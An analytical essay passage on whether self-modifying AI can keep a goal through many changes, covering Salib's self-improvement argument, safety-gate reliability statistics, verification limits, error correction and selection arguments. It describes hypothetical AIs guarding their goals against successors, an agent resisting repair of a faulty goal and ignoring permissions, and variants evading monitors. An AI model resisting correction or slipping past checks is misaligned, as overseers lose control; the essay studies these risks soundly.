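
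### Declining to improve

If an AI wants to keep its goal but cannot ensure that a successor would share it, it may prefer not to build one. The law professor Peter Salib makes this argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He imagines an AI whose developers trained it to make paper clips. It earned its rewards by bending metal, so it came to value bending for its own sake. It then trains a more capable successor with the same rewards, but the successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting instead. The successor makes more paper clips, but it is also a powerful rival to the first AI for the world's metal.

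Making exact copies might not solve the problem. If the AI's goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, each copy is a competitor. Moving to faster hardware is safer, although Salib suspects that a large change in speed could still give the AI new priorities.

Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on when it becomes able to do so, to recognise the danger, and to give a successor the right goal. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest of these and giving a successor the right goal the hardest. On that view, AIs of roughly human ability would want to pause until they had solved the alignment problem for themselves. If they solved it before they could improve themselves, they would have no reason to pause.

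Salib's argument shows that a rational AI would be careful about building a successor, but not that it would refuse to. Suppose the AI expects to achieve 1 unit of its goal without a successor, 10 units through a successor that shares the goal, and nothing through one that doesn't. It does better on average by building the successor whenever the chance that the successor shares its goal is above 10%. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon has even less to lose. To reach Salib's conclusion, an AI would have to think it very unlikely that the successor would share its goal, or regard a hostile successor as much worse than achieving nothing.

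Competition could also push AIs into improvements that none of them wants. Salib replies that AIs may be able to make binding agreements with one another more easily than people can. But his prediction of a pause in improvement applies only if AIs decide whether they are improved, and developers can keep improving a system that would prefer not to change.

### Wanting to keep a goal and being able to

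Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent and Salib's paper-clip maker have the same motive. But the realistic agent knows exactly what goal each possible successor would have, while the paper-clip maker cannot even find its own goal among its billions of parameters. Everitt and colleagues call this knowledge an important assumption to relax, and suggest that an agent should be able to learn what its modifications do. Current AI systems are much closer to the paper-clip maker. A strong motive would make such a system examine every change carefully, but the system could reject only the changes it recognised as harmful.

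Once a harmful change has altered an agent's goal, the agent has a reason to preserve the wrong goal, because a realistic agent judges each option by the goal it has at the time. Suppose a faulty rewrite leaves the file assistant wanting to finish tasks quickly, with or without permission. Repairing the fault would slow it down, so it now has a reason to resist the repair, just as its original goal gave it a reason to avoid the fault.

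## How risk adds up over many changes

An agent that has acquired the wrong goal may resist correction, so one bad rewrite can be permanent. What matters for such a system is its chance of getting through a whole series of changes without a bad one. If every change has the same probability p of destroying the designated property, and the failures are independent, then:

```
chance that the property survives n changes = (1 − p)^n
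```

A risk of one in a million per change leaves a 37% chance of surviving a million changes, and about 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving ten million. To have a 99% chance of surviving them all, a system needs much smaller risks:

| Number of changes | Largest risk per change |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

Ordinary software maintenance is far less reliable than this. Capers Jones estimated that 7% of repairs introduce a new defect. At that rate, the chance of making 100 repairs without introducing one is about 0.07%. Most of those defects would be minor, but 7% is still far higher than 1 in 100 billion.

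### What testing can establish

Suppose engineers test a gate on N proposed changes, chosen at random from the kind it will face, and it never accepts a bad one. If the gate's true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/N. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives an example from a RAND study of self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe.

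By the same rule, engineers who want 95% confidence in a 99% chance of surviving n changes need about 300 × n tests without a failure. For a billion changes, that is 300 billion tests. A system that relied on its own history would need 300 million changes without a failure to justify the next million.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software that controls aircraft and reactors. Software does not wear out. It fails when an input triggers a fault already in the code, and failures are unpredictable because inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. If a flight-control system may fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights, its average time to failure must be about ten billion hours. Testers would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure if they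 ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

Engineers normally repair faults as they find them, and can try to predict later reliability from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its testers had removed one bug and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs. But by then failures would be so rare that finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

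*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why removing faults improves reliability much more slowly over time. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so testers remove those first and are left with faults that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

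These waiting times are for tests run at the speed of real use. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing could take far less time if a system acts rarely and runs quickly. A system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second per test would need only 16 days of testing. A gate might well be this kind of system. At that speed, 300 billion tests would take one machine about 950 years, but 10,000 machines could finish them in five weeks.

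Computing power is therefore a much smaller obstacle than it was in 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their earlier paper and agree that cheap computers have made very long tests feasible. They add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether testers can trust the test oracle, which decides whether each result is correct. For a gate, the oracle would have to judge whether each accepted rewrite broke the property. If the oracle missed the same kind of dangerous change as the gate, the gate could pass all 300 billion tests and still accept such a change.

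Requiring separately written gates to agree, as with separately written proof checkers, would help if their errors were independent. But testers cannot confirm independence for failures this rare. Butler and Finelli consider programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often as independence would imply. A century of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure. In an experiment they cite, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicted, probably in part because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly.

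### Carrying evidence over to the next version

Even if a program never changes, a record of running without failure supports only modest predictions. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an assessor who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability, and then sees it run for t hours without failing, should give it a 50% chance of running another t hours without failing. To be 99% confident that it will run for a given period without failing, the assessor needs a failure-free record 99 times as long as that period.

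A system's past record becomes less relevant after a change, because there is no upper limit to the damage a bad repair can do. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair other than running the new version for a long time without trouble. An assessor might instead rely on the record of the method that produces the changes. After n successes in n attempts, a similar calculation gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the chance that the next attempt succeeds. After 100 good rewrites, the next one would still have about a 1% chance of failing.

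When there is good reason to think that a new version is at least as safe as the previous one, an assessor can use conservative Bayesian inference to keep part of the previous version's safety record as evidence. The assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, such as "I am 99% sure that this version is no worse than the last", and then works out the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

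*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* applies the method to an update of a self-driving car. The assessor begins with 90% confidence that version A is a hundred times safer than a human driver. After 69 million miles without a death, the assessor can be 95% confident that A is at least as safe as a human. The developers then release version B, and the assessor wants the same assurance about it:

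| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles B must drive without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80% confidence, B needs more miles than A did, because the assessor had a strong direct belief about A's safety but knows about B only through the comparison. A longer clean record for A can even weaken the case for B, because it suggests that A is extraordinarily safe, and on the most pessimistic reading those are exactly the cases where B is worse than A.

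An assessor of a self-modifying system has to compare each new version with the previous one, and their doubts about these comparisons compound just as the risks do. If they are 99% confident that each change did not make the system worse, and the doubts are independent, they can be only about 37% confident that none of 100 changes did.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, studied how much testing a new version adds to the confidence carried over from the old one. In one example, an assessor is 99% sure that an old safety system fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that its replacement is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case estimate of the replacement's failure rate is 11%. Ten tests without a failure reduce this to about 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to just over 0.1%. More testing cannot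 bring it below 0.1%, because the assessor has expressed no confidence in any lower rate. This limit no longer applies if the assessor is confident enough that the old system was perfect, since the replacement may then be perfect too.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against applying one's beliefs about the old system to the new one, even when the new one is certain to be no worse. An improvement might turn a terrible system into a mediocre one. Tests would quickly have exposed the terrible system, but the mediocre one may pass them, so a clean result is weaker evidence that the new system is good than it would have been for the old one.

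Evidence also loses value when a system stays the same but its surroundings change, as they did when the file assistant's company introduced delegated permission. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has a clean record in winter and must now drive in summer. Although the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 clean winter runs can replace only about 120 summer runs, and further winter runs soon add almost nothing.

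Developers can limit the danger while they collect new evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which developers deploy a vehicle in stages and use safe operation so far to predict how long it will remain safe. A self-modifying system could expand its use of each new version in the same way, but each stage takes time, so it could not change very quickly.

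### Risks that many changes share

The formula (1 − p)^n assumes that each change brings a separate risk. But much of the doubt about a system may concern something all its changes share. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a gate's proof and everything in its trusted base are correct, in which case the gate never accepts a bad change. The property then has at least a 99% chance of surviving any number of changes. With a separate 1% risk at each change, it would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 changes and about 1 chance in 23,000 of surviving 1,000.

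This is why Yudkowsky wanted a billion changes with no significant independent risk at each one. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) draw a similar distinction for ordinary software. Removing a program's bugs and proving that none remain is evidence that the program may be perfect, not that it has some particular small failure rate. Nobody can easily test a gate well enough to show that it errs only once in 100 billion changes, but a proof might justify 99% confidence that it never errs. Littlewood and Strigini add that engineers have not kept figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Any such 99% figure therefore rests largely on judgement.

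Jacob Steinhardt's proposal, by contrast, allows a system to keep taking risks as long as no change lowers the expected value of its quality score, which lies between 0 and 1 and stays at 0 after a catastrophe. If X_t is the score after t changes, the requirement is:

```
expected value of X_(t+1), given everything known after t changes  ≥  X_t
```

Mathematicians call a sequence like this a submartingale, or a martingale if the two sides are always equal. Benja Fallenstein gave a short proof that the requirement protects the system:

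1. No change lowers the expected score, so the average of X_t over all possible histories is at least the starting score, X_0.
2. The score is 0 after a catastrophe and never more than 1 otherwise. Its average is therefore no greater than the probability that no catastrophe has happened.
3. So the probability that no catastrophe has happened is at least X_0, however large t is.

The proof does not assume that the risks are independent, but it does rule out a constant risk. The score would have to rise after every success to make up for the chance of failure, and it cannot rise above 1. A system that starts at 0.99 could take a 0.5% risk if success raised its score to 0.995. Success after a second risk of the same size would bring the score almost to 1, so the system could not take a third.

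Fallenstein's objection that this restates the problem is correct but incomplete. The system's probability of never having a catastrophe is a score that always meets the requirement. A suitable score that starts at 0.99 therefore exists only if the system already has at least a 99% chance of staying safe. The difficulty is finding a score that engineers can calculate.

Steinhardt imagined a score that combined the present danger with what the system had learned, to show how the restatement could still help. Ordinary invariants are a precedent because they also replace a claim about an entire run with a condition on individual steps, which is easier to check.

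Yudkowsky asked where the statistical guarantees behind such a score would come from. He thought testing could supply them only if every case was drawn independently from the same distribution, since any shift in context would break the guarantee. Steinhardt answered that some statistical tests do not need that assumption. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) supports him on independence, because its conservative method does not require independent tests. The winter and summer example shows that the concern about context is harder to answer.

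Small errors in the score can also accumulate. If a system overestimates the expected score by ε at every change, its guarantee can fall by ε each time, or by n × ε after n changes. To lose no more than one percentage point over a billion changes, the system needs an ε of at most 1 in 100 billion. The limit was the same for independent failures, although errors in the score might partly cancel if some were underestimates.

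### Working within a fixed risk budget

A system can also survive indefinitely if its risks shrink fast enough. The chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the individual chances, whether or not the failures are independent. If the first change carries a 0.5% risk, the second 0.25%, the third 0.125% and so on, the total risk never exceeds 1%.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studied what a gate has to give up to stay within such a budget. Let δ_n be the probability that the gate accepts the nth proposal if it is unsafe, and TPR_n (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Scrivens wants a gate that meets two conditions:

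```
δ_1 + δ_2 + δ_3 + ...        is finite      (bounded risk)
TPR_1 + TPR_2 + TPR_3 + ...  is infinite    (unlimited improvement)
```

The first condition, a finite sum, implies a positive chance of never accepting an unsafe change. This chance can be small, so Scrivens's description of such a system as "almost surely safe" is too strong. If δ_n is 1/(n + 1)², for example, the sum is about 0.64, but if every proposal is unsafe and the errors are independent, the gate has a 50% chance of never accepting one. The gate is certain to stop making mistakes eventually, but that doesn't help if the first mistake was irreversible.

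Scrivens then considers gates that work as classifiers, judging each proposal by a limited set of measured features. Safe and unsafe proposals overlap on these features, so a stricter gate rejects more of both. The result is an inequality in which C is a constant and β is between 0 and 1:

```
TPR_n  ≤  C × δ_n^β
```

If β = 2/3 and the risk falls as 1/n², the chance of accepting a safe proposal is at most C/n^(4/3). These chances have a finite sum, so the gate will almost surely stop accepting improvements at some point. Scrivens proves that this happens whenever the risk falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p greater than 1, provided that the safe and unsafe distributions are not too different. But some slower schedules also have a finite sum, such as 1/(n ln² n), and Scrivens acknowledges that the best classifier may be able to meet both conditions under them.

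The result for a finite number of proposals is more useful in practice. Suppose the gate gives each proposal a score, and the scores of safe and unsafe proposals form two bell curves of the same width. Let Δ be the distance between their averages in standard deviations, N the number of proposals and B the total risk budget. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the sum of the true positive rates can be at most:

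```
N × Φ( Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ )
```

With a million proposals, a budget of 1 and a separation of 1, Φ⁻¹(B/N) is about −4.75. Adding the separation of 1 gives −3.75, and about 87 millionths of the area under the curve lies below that point, so the ceiling is about 87. If the gate received a million safe proposals and a million unsafe ones, and accepted one unsafe proposal on average, it could accept at most about 87 of the safe ones. A verifier that accepted half of the safe proposals and none of the unsafe ones would accept 500,000.

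A budget of 1 is generous, because it gives the unsafe proposals about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The formula gives very different ceilings for other budgets and separations:

| Separation | How often a safe proposal outscores an unsafe one | Ceiling with a budget of 1 | Ceiling with a budget of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 53% | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 76% | 87 | 2 |
| 3 | 98% | 40,000 | 4,500 |
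| 5 | 99.98% | 597,000 | 270,000 |

Scrivens reports separations of 0.059 to 0.091 for three physical control systems, and classifiers of that quality would be practically useless as gates. But separation depends on how much information the gate has about each proposal. Averaging 25 tests with independent errors would raise a separation of 1 to 5, and the ceiling would then exceed the verifier's 500,000. Scrivens correctly argues that the theorem still applies to a group of classifiers, because the group is itself a classifier, but the group may have a much higher ceiling. Knight and Leveson's experiment gives a better reason for caution, since 25 tests that all fail on the same hard cases would raise separation far less than 25 independent ones.

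The two curves could also move closer together over time, because an optimiser that learned which unsafe changes score well would propose more of them.

### When a verifier can do better

Scrivens gives an example of a verifier for changes to a robot controller. Engineers have already checked the original controller in a fixed set of situations, where its path always stays at least a distance m from any obstacle. Suppose changing the controller's parameters by one unit can shift its path by at most L. Any new controller whose parameters are less than m/L from the original's then shifts the path by less than m, so it cannot hit anything in those situations. The verifier accepts exactly these controllers, so it never accepts one that is unsafe in those situations, and it still accepts some improvements.

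Scrivens concludes that safety gates should use verification instead of classification. But this verifier also accepts or rejects each proposal based on a single measurement, the distance from the original parameters. It avoids the ceiling because no controller within the allowed distance is unsafe, so the overlap that the theorem assumes is missing. A classifier that used the same measurement could do just as well. Avoiding the ceiling depends on finding a measurement that separates some of the safe proposals from all the unsafe ones, and a proof is one way to know that a measurement does this.

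Finding such a measurement may be hard. Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, an early language model, with 147,456 adjustable parameters. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. Nobody has a comparable margin for loyalty to a goal. All 50 changes sampled from the accepted region kept perplexity below the limit. But the guarantee depends on an estimate of L, which Scrivens made from samples and multiplied by five as a precaution. Scrivens proved the necessary bound only for systems with up to 17,408 parameters.

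The robot verifier also limits how far the system can change. It can accept any number of new controllers, but they must all stay within a fixed distance of the one the engineers checked. Somebody has to verify a new starting point before the system can go further. Scrivens's second condition depends on the number of accepted changes, not their size, so a gate can meet it even if the system never moves far from where it began.

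Scrivens assumes that proposals vary continuously, as a neural network's parameters do. Edits to source code are discrete, so neither the impossibility theorem nor the robot verifier applies directly to a system that rewrites its own code. Milawa is better evidence for that case. Its gate checks a proof instead of measuring a distance, and the checkers it accepted were very different from the original.

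### How growing models can defeat their own tests

A gate that relies on test data faces another problem if the system can make its own models more complex. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. The agent may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever this improves its results on the data it has.

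A polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels on 20 different numbers, including labels chosen by coin toss. If the agent keeps raising the degree, each step will look like an improvement by its own standard. It will eventually get a perfect score on its 20 examples, but that score will be no evidence of how it will do on new cases.

The usual measure of how flexible a family of models is is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d, it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues consider all the models an agent could reach under its own rule for changing itself. They prove that the agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if the VC dimension of this whole collection, or some similar measure, is bounded. The guarantee is that, with enough data, the agent will probably do almost as well as the best model available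 to it, whatever the source of the data.

The bound has to cover everything the agent might become, because limiting each version separately is not enough. Each version could use a single fixed rule, which is as inflexible as a version can be, and the agent could still reach every possible rule through its changes.

Wang and colleagues propose a gate that accepts a new version only if it beats the current one by a set margin on separate validation data and stays within a complexity limit set by how much data the agent has. Every accepted change then probably improves the agent's true performance. The proof assumes that all the data are independent draws from one unchanging source, so it doesn't cover a change in circumstances such as delegated permission.

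The theorem also concerns guarantees that hold for every possible source of data. An agent whose complexity grows without limit loses this guarantee, though it may still learn well from the data it encounters. "Performance" here means predictive accuracy, so a version could predict better than the last and still ignore permissions, unless the people who chose the measure had included them.

The validation data must also be separate from the data the agent used to choose its changes. Suppose an agent tries 100 useless changes, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing a test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is over 99%. A second test on fresh data would reject such a change 95% of the time, but repeating the test on the same data would produce the same lucky result.

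## Whether error correction can hold off drift indefinitely

Engineers can also reduce the risk of losing something important by keeping several copies, so that intact copies can repair a damaged one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that such methods could preserve the values of an institution run on artificial general intelligence (AGI) for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They define AGI as AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, whom Landry has mentored, argue nearly the opposite. They think machinery that maintains itself will lose whatever goal its designers gave it, because selection will favour the parts best at lasting and spreading. They call this substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material a system is made of.

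### Voting among copies

Suppose a copy of a file has a 1 in 1,000 chance of suffering damage in any year. An archivist keeps three copies, compares them once a year and replaces any that differs from the other two. The archivist loses the file only if at least two copies suffer damage in the same year. If the damage is independent, the chance of this is:

```
3 × (1/1,000)² × (999/1,000) + (1/1,000)³  ≈  3 in a million
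```

Each extra pair of copies makes the yearly risk several hundred times smaller:

| Copies | Chance of losing the file in one year | Chance of losing it within a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 in a million | 95% |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 0.0035% |

The yearly repair is essential because damage would build up without it. After a thousand years without repair, there would be a 69% chance that at least two of the three copies were damaged, slightly worse than the 63% chance of damage to a single copy.

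Storing whole copies also takes more space than necessary. Finnveden and colleagues point out that error-correcting codes, which add calculated extra digits to a message, can make the chance of error arbitrarily small while multiplying the storage needed by only a small constant, provided the message is long enough.

### Computing with unreliable parts

A running system has to calculate as well as store, and the device that counts the votes can fail too. John von Neumann showed in lectures in 1952 how to compute reliably even so. He replaced each wire with a bundle of wires that all carry the same signal. Many small voters then each take three wires at random from the bundle and pass on the majority value. If a fraction x of the wires is wrong and each voter makes a mistake with probability e, the fraction of wrong wires after the vote is:

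```
e + (1 − 2e) × (3x² − 2x³)
```

If each voter errs 1% of the time, one round of voting reduces the share of wrong wires in a bundle from 10% to 3.7%. A second round reduces it to 1.4%, and it then stays close to 1%. The bundle as a whole is reliable even though no single wire is. But above a threshold error rate of one in six for the voters, the bundle decays until half its wires are wrong and it carries no signal.

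According to Finnveden and colleagues, the hardware this kind of protection requires for each step grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. A computation of a billion billion steps therefore needs only about twice as much hardware per step as one of a billion steps.

Von Neumann's design relies on an engineer to lay out the bundles. The computer scientist Peter Gács asked whether a system could organise its own error correction, with no part of it exempt from noise. He studied cellular automata, in which each cell updates its state based on the states of its neighbours, and assumed that every cell has a small chance of error at each step. It is hard to keep even one bit of information indefinitely in a single row of cells, because when a stretch of 1s meets a stretch of 0s, nothing at the boundary shows which is the error. Many researchers suspected that every such row must eventually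 lose all information about its initial state.

In a 1986 paper, and more fully in 2001, Gács proved that an infinite row of noisy cells can remember and compute forever if the noise is weak enough, which others had thought impossible. In his construction, blocks of cells simulate larger and more reliable cells, blocks of those simulate still larger ones, and so on. Each level repairs damage too extensive for the level below. The hierarchy exists only as patterns in the noisy cells, so it has to repair itself constantly, including the instructions for making repairs. A finite row will eventually fail, but the time this takes grows very quickly with its length.

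Gács's result is strong evidence against the idea that small errors must add up to failure in any sufficiently long-lived system. But in his model, noise disturbs only what the cells contain, and the rule for updating them never changes. Real machinery wears out, and a system that builds its own replacement parts might build parts that follow a slightly different rule.

### Discrete values and independent errors

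All these results assume that the stored values are discrete. A digital circuit that receives a voltage of 0.93 reads it as 1 and passes on a clean 1, which removes the error. An analogue recording has no fixed set of values to round to, so its errors accumulate. After 100 successive copies with independent errors of 1% each, it will typically be off by about 10%. Finnveden and colleagues think the assumption is safe for AI, because almost all AI systems run on discrete numbers and a digital computer can imitate an analogue one as closely as necessary.

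It is harder to ensure that the copies fail independently. If the archivist's building has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being destroyed by fire each year, the yearly risk of losing all three copies rises from 3 in a million to 13 in a million, and adding more copies in the same building cannot reduce it below 10 in a million. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore spread the copies across the Earth, and eventually across space, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Distance does not protect against a fault that every copy shares. Ariane 5's backup unit, for example, ran the same code as the main one and failed in the same way.

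A perfectly preserved file also guarantees only stable bits, and the system that reads the file may come to act on it differently.

### Drift that comes from learning

Finnveden and colleagues accept that error correction does not protect against changes that result from processing data correctly. An AI that pursues a goal in the real world has to learn facts and adjust its habits. If its goal is spread through the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, then some of what it learns might shift the goal. They suggest several remedies:

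- Resetting: the institution often returns each system to an earlier, thoroughly tested state, so that it has little time to drift.
- Consulting fresh copies: for a difficult or high-stakes decision, the institution starts several unaltered copies of the original system, briefs each one differently and lets them discuss the answer.
- Voting: many systems with slightly different experience judge the question independently, and the majority decides.
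- Avoiding dangerous inputs: the institution keeps its systems away from any information or argument that reliably makes them disagree or abandon the original values.

Suppose the file assistant has been at work for ten years when its company introduces delegated permission, and it must decide whether a certain deletion is allowed. A fresh copy of version 0 has picked up no bad habits, but it doesn't know what delegated permission is. Someone has to explain it, and the explanation may influence the answer, so Finnveden and colleagues want several copies to receive the facts in different orders. If the verdict depends on the order, something has gone wrong. They also warn that a summary can make almost any good decision sound terrible by leaving out a crucial fact. A poorly informed copy might therefore see drift where there is none.

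Voting works well against random drift. If five assistants each have an independent 1% chance of having drifted, the chance that three or more have drifted is about 1 in 100,000. But if one persuasive lesson shifts all five in the same direction, they will vote unanimously for the wrong answer.

Resetting conflicts with self-improvement, because a system that keeps returning to version 0 does not get better. For work that requires long experience, Finnveden and colleagues would have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones and approve what they produce. To build a more capable successor, they would make it only slightly stronger than each of its testers and use many testers at once. They admit that tests could miss a system that misbehaves only when it sees something easy to recognise but very hard for testers to produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. They propose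 supervising the system whenever such an input appears, or inspecting its internal computations for signs of bad intentions.

Avoiding dangerous inputs is the most dependable remedy, but it requires the institution to give up the most. In the extreme case, the institution would halt philosophical and technological progress so that it never met a question its founders had not considered. It would then resemble the gate that rejects every change. Finnveden and colleagues are "especially confident" that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because complete stagnation would be enough. They are more cautious about an institution that keeps learning. They think it more likely than not that such an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They also assume that people have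 already learned to give AI systems roughly the intended goals, and that the institution has no serious military or economic rival.

### The argument that selection will win

Landry and Ellen's argument concerns a different kind of system. Ellen (2025), in *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*, calls it fully autonomous AI. It learns continually and maintains its own hardware without human help, so it includes the mines, factories and power stations that supply its parts. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (Petillo, 2024) sets out the argument in nine steps, of which these are the main ones:

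1. Self-maintaining machinery keeps changing, and its changes have effects that no controller can fully predict.
2. Some of these changes make parts of the machinery better at lasting or spreading.
3. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the original goal.
4. Holding selection back would take more control than any system can have.
5. The machinery needs conditions that people cannot survive. Making chips, for example, involves melting silicon at over 1,400°C.
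6. The machinery will therefore eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, whatever its original goal.

Petillo tries only to show that the argument is plausible and does not say whether he believes it. Whether a designated property can survive depends on the first four steps. The last two concern what would happen to people.

### Whether selection has anything to work on

Under the standard models, as Gabora and Steel (2024) describe them, natural selection works through heritable differences that affect how fast things replicate. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports three similar criteria: replicators must multiply, produce offspring like themselves, and do so inexactly, so replicators that copy themselves perfectly cannot evolve.

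Price's equation, named after George Price, makes this precise. If fitness is the number of copies each thing leaves, scaled so that the average is 1, then over one generation:

```
change in the average trait  =  covariance of fitness and trait
                                + average change during copying
```

The second average gives more weight to things that leave more copies. If all the copies are identical, the covariance is zero. If copying is also perfect, the second term is zero and nothing changes. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky (2007) used the equation to ask whether tiny machines that copied themselves with digital accuracy would evolve. A later LessWrong summary of the post gives his answer as "probably won't". Large changes require plenty of variation, and the same trait must remain an advantage for many generations.

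It would be convenient if selection stopped once copying became accurate enough. The chemist Manfred Eigen did find a threshold of accuracy in 1971, but it has a different meaning. Suppose a sequence has L digits, copying gets each digit wrong with probability u, and the original multiplies σ times as fast as its mutants. The original persists in the population only if:

```
σ × (1 − u)^L > 1,   or roughly   L < ln(σ) / u
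```

If σ is 2 and u is 1 in 1,000, the sequence can have at most about 690 digits. If u is 1 in 100 million, it can have about 69 million. In a longer sequence, errors build up faster than selection can remove them. Eigen's threshold limits how much information selection can preserve, but species within that limit continue to evolve.

It also protects only properties that help their carriers multiply. If a part of the file assistant spreads faster without its permission check, then σ is less than 1 for the original, and the inequality fails at every level of accuracy. More accurate copying can only delay the first appearance of the faster variant, because once that variant exists, accurate copying preserves it just as well as the original.

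For random copying errors, however, the delay can be longer than the life of the universe. A 256-bit checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and a random error has about 1 chance in 10^77 of leaving it unchanged. A system could make 10^30 faulty copies every second for 30 billion years and have about 1 chance in 10^29 of accepting even one of them. A commenter on Ellen's *The convergent dynamic we missed* (2023) proposed a similar protection, in which many copies of an AI keep checking one another's software and shut down any copy whose software has changed.

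Ellen replied that methods for correcting flipped bits do not extend to viruses, a neural network's mistakes or a whole production line. In *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*, Ellen argues that most variation in such a system would not come from copying errors, because learning produces new code by design and factories never make two physically identical parts. This seems right, and it defeats the simple argument from perfect copying. A checksum can confirm that a file matches the intended one, but not that the system should have written it.

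Hardware can even pass on a fault that appears in no blueprint. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes an example from Chris Phoenix, in which a construction error in a robot arm makes the arms it builds more likely to have the same error. Ken Thompson's infected compiler worked in much the same way, since each build passed on the infection even though the source code was clean. David Wheeler's remedy for infected compilers might also work for hardware. Engineers could have an unrelated factory build an arm from the same blueprint and compare the two arms.

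### What correction has to catch

Variants with an advantage can appear constantly without doing lasting harm, as long as correction removes them faster than they spread. Suppose a variant has a 3% advantage, so that its share of the population initially grows by a factor of 1.03 per generation. If monitors remove 5% of its copies in each generation, the factor falls to 1.03 × 0.95, or about 0.98, and the variant dies out. If they remove only 1%, the factor is about 1.02 and the variant spreads. So someone can deny that evolution will occur without assuming, as Ellen claims they must, that none of quadrillions of variants ever has any advantage.

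However, monitors can remove only what they detect. *The convergent dynamic we missed* argues that error correction therefore selects for harmful variants that escape detection. This is the strongest argument that drift can't be held off indefinitely. Repeating an inspection helps little, because a variant that passes once probably has some feature that the inspection can't detect.

A scheduled reset does not have this weakness, because it erases everything that has changed since the master copy was made, whether or not anybody noticed the change. A harmful variant could survive only in something the reset leaves unchanged, such as the master copy, the hardware, or knowledge that the system needs to keep. Resets are therefore Finnveden and colleagues' best answer to Ellen, but the more knowledge a system needs to keep, the less of the system a reset covers.

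Ellen's broader claim, in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* (2025), is that control must always fall short. A controller has to detect what is happening, model it, simulate what will follow, compare the result with some standard and correct it. Ellen argues that a controller does this only through its digital processing, while evolution acts through every physical interaction between the machinery and the world, so the controller will miss most effects.

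A controller will miss some changes to a system, but it may not need to catch most of them. To preserve a property, it has to catch the changes that would break that property, and how hard these are to catch depends on the property. A thermostat cannot predict the weather, but it keeps a room at 20°C by measuring the temperature and correcting it. A filter that removes the symbol # from a program's output does not need to predict what the program will do. Ellen's examples illustrate how the difficulty varies. A system can correct a flipped bit by checking a stored copy. Whether the word "kill" is an error in a sentence depends on the context. A neural network's bad behaviour may not appear until a particular input triggers it. It is unclear what would count as an error in an entire automated economy.

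Petillo treats the claim that necessary control exceeds possible control as a separate premise and leaves its proof out of his summary. In the discussion, Ellen and readers agreed that this premise is the crux. When one reader asked where to find the proof, Ellen did not provide it and answered that people first had to understand the overall shape of the argument.

Another reader objected that small errors need not compound, since backups and safety margins keep failure rates very low in many complicated systems. Ellen replied that backups work well in aircraft because the code is not constantly changing. A further reply gave the example of the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight, after two earlier crashes had led to tighter controls. Several small oversights had combined in a way that nobody was looking for. The example shows that control can fail badly, which the objector had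 not denied, but it doesn't show that failures must accumulate.

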